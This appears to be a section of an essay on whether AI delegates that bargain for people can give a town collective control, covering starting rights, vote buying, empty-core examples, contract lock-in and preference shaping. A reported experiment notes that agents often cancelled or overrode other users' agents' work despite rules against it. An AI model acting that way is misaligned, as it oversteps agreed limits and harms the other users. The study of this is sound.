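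## Whether many agreements add up to control over the whole

Suppose AI delegates overcame every obstacle described so far. A town of 1,000 residents could then make and keep thousands of agreements a day, none of which left anybody worse off. Collective control means choosing shared outcomes together and being able to change that choice later. The residents might still lack it, because every agreement starts from rights that somebody has already assigned and preferences that people already have.

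### Who sets the starting rights

Suppose a developer would gain £300,000 from building on a meadow beside a town of 1,000 residents. Each resident would pay up to £100 to keep the meadow but would want £1,000 to give it up. If the developer has the right to build, the residents can offer at most £100,000, so the developer builds. If the residents have the right to keep the meadow, they would want £1m to give it up, which is more than the developer would gain, so the meadow stays. The outcome depends on who has the right at the start, even though bargaining is free and nobody holds out.

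A gap that large is realistic. For environmental goods, Medema and Zerbe report surveys in which people wanted 2 to 19 times as much to accept a loss as they would pay to prevent it. One reason is that a person's budget limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. Others are that some things, such as the Grand Canyon, have no close substitute, and that people feel losses more strongly than gains. Medema and Zerbe conclude that bargaining can still be efficient, but that the result may depend on who starts with the rights.

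Bargaining can't settle who holds a right at the start, because that determines who pays whom. Krier accepts this and calls the allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would start with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and use democratic politics to change them.

This is a reasonable answer, since a society doesn't have to assign every right from scratch. But the law leaves many small rights vague, partly because trading them was impractical. Once delegates can charge for an hour of quiet or a truck's passage, people have a reason to fight over who owns the right, and legislators have far more to decide. Krier describes today's political systems as slow, captured and dysfunctional. He expects delegates to improve them, but if the bargaining starts before that happens, whoever gains most from it will have more money to spend on influencing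 the rules.

People also follow starting rights that aren't in the law. Medema and Zerbe describe research on Shasta County in California, where the law on straying cattle differed between two halves of the county. Cattle owners in both halves took responsibility for the damage their animals did, because their neighbours expected it. A delegate that knew only the law would have told some of them that they owed nothing, and might have destroyed an arrangement that worked well without negotiation.

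### Whether money or votes decide

The residents would win a vote on the meadow by 1,000 to 1, but the developer would win if the meadow went to the highest bidder. Somebody has to choose between voting and bidding, and neither method is a neutral way to make that choice, because the side that wins under a method would use it to choose that same method.

Constitutions already deal with this to some extent. People may sell their cars but not their votes or a court's verdict. Lawmakers can also combine the rules, as in emissions trading, where they cap total pollution and companies trade the permits. The town could vote to allow 50 trucks a day and let delivery companies bid for the places. Residents would then decide how much traffic they live with, and the bidding would determine only which companies get through. This seems the most promising way to use Krier's two modes together.

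Voting works only if money can't buy the votes, and dependable agreements make vote buying harder to prevent. Suppose each resident has a 1 in 40 chance of casting the deciding vote on the meadow. Losing the meadow would cost a resident £1,000, so selling their vote costs them £25 on average, and a delegate that looked only at payoffs would advise them to accept £30. The developer could buy 501 votes for about £15,000. Secret ballots discourage this today because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. A delegate that could prove how it had voted would remove that protection, so the law would have to forbid such proofs and make vote sales unenforceable.

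One of Krier's guardrails also mixes the two modes. People who repeatedly name very high prices would have their "voting weight fade". If this applied outside the bargaining club, a family with a good reason for its high price would lose influence in the system meant to count everyone equally.

### When no agreement is stable

In 1981 the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example in which three parties can't reach a stable agreement even though bargaining is free. Two factories, A and B, have the right to emit smoke, which raises a laundry's costs. Working separately, A earns 3, B earns 8 and the laundry earns 24 (in thousands of dollars per period). They can earn more by cooperating:

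| Who cooperates | Joint profit | Gain over working separately |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15 | 4 |
| A and the laundry | 31 | 4 |
| B and the laundry | 36 | 4 |
| All three | 40 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both factories to close and for the laundry to share its profit of 40 with them. For this deal to last, each pair must receive at least what it could earn by leaving. The three pairs could earn 15, 31 and 36, which add up to 82. That sum counts each party twice, so the three together need at least 41, but they have only 40. However they divide the money, some pair can gain by leaving.

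Suppose A gets 4.75, B gets 9.75 and the laundry gets 25.5. B and the laundry get 35.25 together but could make 36 without A, so they leave. A drops to 3 and can then tempt one of them away with a better offer. This can go on forever, a situation economists call an empty core.

The outcome here also depends on who holds the rights at the start. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, explain that the problem disappears if the factories must pay for the damage their smoke causes. Together they can earn at most 15 but would cause damage of 16, so they close and the laundry keeps its 40.

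In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, a reply to Aivazian and Callen, Coase accepted their arithmetic but not their conclusion. He calculated that if the parties endlessly switched between pairs, they would average about 4.33, 9.33 and 25.33, each less than that party would get from the three-way deal above. They would therefore be happy to sign a contract that lasted for years and contained penalties. For example, a factory that reopened might owe the laundry 10 per period, and the laundry might owe 20 to any factory it abandoned for a deal with the other. Medema and Zerbe think that Coase and a later author showed the original claim was wrong.

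AI delegates could make such penalties easier to write and enforce. But Coase's solution requires all three parties to sign before any two do. Suppose B and the laundry sign a binding contract first and secure their gain of 4. Bringing in A later adds only 1, so A can gain at most 1, however good its delegate is. An equal split among all three would have given it about 1.67. Both factories may still close, so the outcome can be efficient, but the party that signs last gets very little. Delegates that negotiate in milliseconds would therefore have a strong reason to race to sign first. A compulsory waiting period would help, but someone with authority over all three parties would have to impose it.

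Cases like this may be uncommon. *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (Robson, 2012) shows that a small change can make the three-way deal stable. If A and B could earn only 12 together instead of 15, a stable deal would require 39.5, and the parties would have 40. Robson calculates that five-sixths of three-party cases have a stable agreement if the amount each pair could earn without the third party is equally likely to be any share of the full gain, from nothing to all of it.

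Real cases aren't random draws, however, and voting can produce the worst ones. If three people vote on how to divide £90, any two of them can take everything. An equal split would lose to a proposal that gives two of them £45 each. The third could then offer one of those two £50 and keep £40. Every division can be outvoted by another in this way, so a town that votes on how to share a factory's payment could have this problem even if its negotiations with the factory went smoothly.

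Robson also finds that transaction costs can keep a large agreement stable. Suppose a deal between two parties costs about 2.67 to make and a deal among all three costs 3. The pairs could then secure only 12.33, 28.33 and 33.33 on their own. The three-way deal needs 37 to give every pair at least that much, and it has exactly 37 left after its cost. Guzzini and Palestrini describe a later example from Aivazian and Callen in which costs have the opposite effect because they rise steeply with the number of parties. AI delegates should therefore make broad agreements more stable if they mostly reduce the cost of large negotiations, and less stable if they mostly make it easier for a few parties to leave and deal separately.

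*Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (Aivazian, Callen and McCracken, 2009) found the same problem in experiments. When no stable deal existed, bargainers reached significantly more inefficient agreements and went in circles in more rounds, especially if rights were poorly defined. This is another reason to settle starting rights before the delegates begin.

### Binding people without binding them forever

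Penalties that make an agreement last can also make it hard to correct. Suppose a factory costs $40m to build and would earn its owner $60m over 30 years. If the town can reopen the deal after the factory is built, it can demand almost all of the $60m, because the owner can't get the $40m back. An owner who expects this won't build. But if nobody can reopen the deal for 30 years, residents are bound by it even if they discover in the second year that the smoke is far more harmful than they thought.

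Krier recognises that constantly renegotiating property rights would destroy investment. He suggests putting a price on stability, much as options markets put a price on volatility. People would agree to leave basic rules alone while keeping others, such as parking rules, open to negotiation. The factory's contract could let the town cancel at any time by repaying the building costs the owner hasn't yet recovered, which would be about $27m after ten years. This would protect the owner, but the town could cancel only if it could afford the payment.

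A large group also needs a rule about who can change its agreement. In the earlier case, 100 people agreed to abstain from a harmful action that later became worth 12 to whoever took it. Everyone would then have gained 2.1 if they had all been free to act. If lifting the ban requires all 100 signatures, any one person can refuse to sign until the others pay them. If it requires only 51, those 51 can do better by exempting only themselves than by lifting the ban for everyone. Each of them gets 12 − 5 = 7, and the other 49 end at −5.1. Requiring 80 signatures doesn't solve this, since 80 people who exempted only themselves would get 4.1 each and leave the other 20 at −8.

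The group could instead let a majority change the rule on condition that the new rule applies to everyone. The majority would then choose between 0 for everyone and 2.1 for everyone. This works well because the 100 people are identical. When people differ, a rule that applies to everyone can still hurt only some of them, as a ban on diesel trucks hurts only the people who own them.

Agreements get harder to change as they accumulate. A bank may have lent money because of the factory's contract, and the town may have promised the factory's taxes to a school. Even if residents can revise each agreement separately, changing one may require reopening all three. Delegates could find the connections quickly and negotiate the changes together, but everyone who had relied on the old arrangement would want compensation.

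### Where preferences come from

Faithful delegates serve their principals' existing preferences. Kulveit thinks that almost all purely economic answers to gradual disempowerment fail because they ignore where those preferences come from. In his view, culture largely determines what people want, so anyone who produces enough of it can shape what they ask for. He points to anonymous Twitter accounts owned by people in India and Pakistan who often have almost no economic power but still influence American politics and even some extremely rich people.

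Suppose each resident of a town would want $500 to accept a factory's smoke. After two years of AI-generated news and entertainment that treat smoke as trivial, they would accept $50. Their delegates faithfully ask for $50, and the factory gets permission for a tenth of the original price. Nobody lied during the negotiation, and nothing went wrong by the usual economic standard. As Medema and Zerbe point out, cost-benefit analysis takes preferences as given, so it can't evaluate a change in them.

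Delegates might themselves shape some of what their principals want. In one of Krier's examples, a health insurer offers a customer a lower premium if the customer's own agent discourages them from buying sugary food. The customer agrees and may be glad of the help, but the insurer is paying to influence them through their most trusted adviser. Krier also imagines delegates "constructing preferences on emerging issues", meaning a delegate would help create the wishes it then represents.

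People have always got their preferences from somewhere, including parents, neighbours and advertisements. A good delegate could make people harder to manipulate, for instance by recording its principal's views and asking about sudden changes. In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, one participant argued that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture and could therefore control them. Someone replied that companies competing for attention will produce whatever attracts it. Someone else guessed that AI content might be about as engaging as content can be even on a small budget, and that if so, groups on humanity's side could compete with only 1% of the funding.

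These defences mostly protect only the person who uses them. A resident can choose what to read but not what the neighbours read, and the neighbours' views affect the votes, customs and prices that the resident lives with. A shared culture is therefore another outcome that depends on everyone. But few people would want a majority to decide what everybody else may read, so it is unclear what good collective control over culture would look like.

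### An experiment with shared resources

Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents with a single agent, using five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for adding code to a program before its release.

In one scenario, four people have 92 jobs waiting on a shared computer system. The jobs need 288 million tokens (the units of text a language model produces), but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs her results for a review on Monday, while Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. Each agent in a team gets only its own user's instructions, while the single agent, called the coordinator, gets everyone's.

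The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models. The figures for the computing budget and the code queue are scores relative to the best possible outcome. The figures for orders and bookings show how often the final result met a particular user's request.

| Setting | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
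| Code queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Orders and bookings | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

The agents sharing the computing budget could exchange messages, but they couldn't make binding agreements or pay one another. Any agent could cancel any job, although the system recorded who had done it. Krier proposes a very different arrangement, so the results are evidence against relying on conversation alone, not against enforceable contracts.

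Many of the failures also had little to do with bargaining. When a team placed an order or made a booking, the agent responsible had nearly always been sent the user's request, but the request arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

Rules that the platform enforced helped a lot. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders and bookings that had failed, and 45.5% of the Opus 5 cases succeeded the second time without any changes. The success rate rose to 73.1% when the platform blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages, and to 78.9% when the platform also allowed notes on each person's part of the order and required that person's agent to approve it. Written instructions helped less. In separate runs, house rules against overriding other agents raised Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 58%, but 73% of the runs still included an override. The two tests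 used different cases, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that enforcement could help delegates keep to an arrangement. However, the researchers chose these rules, not the users.

Giving the team a leader also raised its score on the computing budget by 13 to 57 percentage points, sometimes above the coordinator's. This may be partly because the leader, unlike the coordinator, was told to spend the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares.

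The coordinator's success is weak evidence for putting one agent in charge of everybody. The users' requests came from a script, so Rosa could not exaggerate. A real person in her position who knew that one agent would rank all the jobs by urgency would have a reason to call her own urgent. The computing teams also had at most 16 members, far fewer than a town has, and the researchers used language models to help write the scenarios.

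### Institutions around the bargaining

Several of the remedies above need somebody with authority over the people bargaining to assign rights, impose a waiting period or stop the sale of votes. Krier gives this role to a state that guarantees the framework by defining and enforcing property rights, contracts, criminal law and constitutional rights. He expects this state to be "a lot leaner" than today's. It might well have fewer employees, but it would still determine who can bargain for what. Holding it to its promises would also be hard, which is the problem Acemoglu identified.

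Kulveit wants a state designed to empower its citizens, which could do more than enforce contracts, for example by giving people an income that didn't depend on their work. But he offers the idea as his best guess and doesn't explain how to keep the state on the citizens' side once it no longer needs them. Control can also become a formality. In one of his examples, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king has very little say in how the government uses it. A critic replied that Britain's kings didn't lose their power quietly, since it took rebellions and an execution. So people may well notice that they are losing control, but they could still lose it, as the kings did.

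Ammann's voluntary coalitions could revise their own decisions, since the same members keep meeting. But they aim to find deals that harm nobody, and what counts as harm depends on the rights people start with. Building on the meadow harms the residents if they have a right to keep it, but otherwise stopping the work harms the developer. A coalition can't decide who has which rights for people who haven't joined it.

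Bodies between the individual and the state, such as unions, town councils and tenants' associations, could help many agreements add up to control over the whole. One of Krier's readers argued that society needs institutions of every size and has no single mechanism at the top. If 10,000 residents formed 100 associations of 100 people each, at most 4,950 pairs of associations would have to negotiate. Members could also question their representative in person and vote for a different one.

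Each extra layer can hide disagreement, though. If each association decides by majority, and the town follows the majority of associations, 51 people in each of 51 associations can win, which is only 2,601 of the 10,000 residents. Delegates could reduce this risk by reporting how many members objected and how strongly, not just which side won. Residents would also need a way to overturn such a result, for example the right to demand a direct vote.
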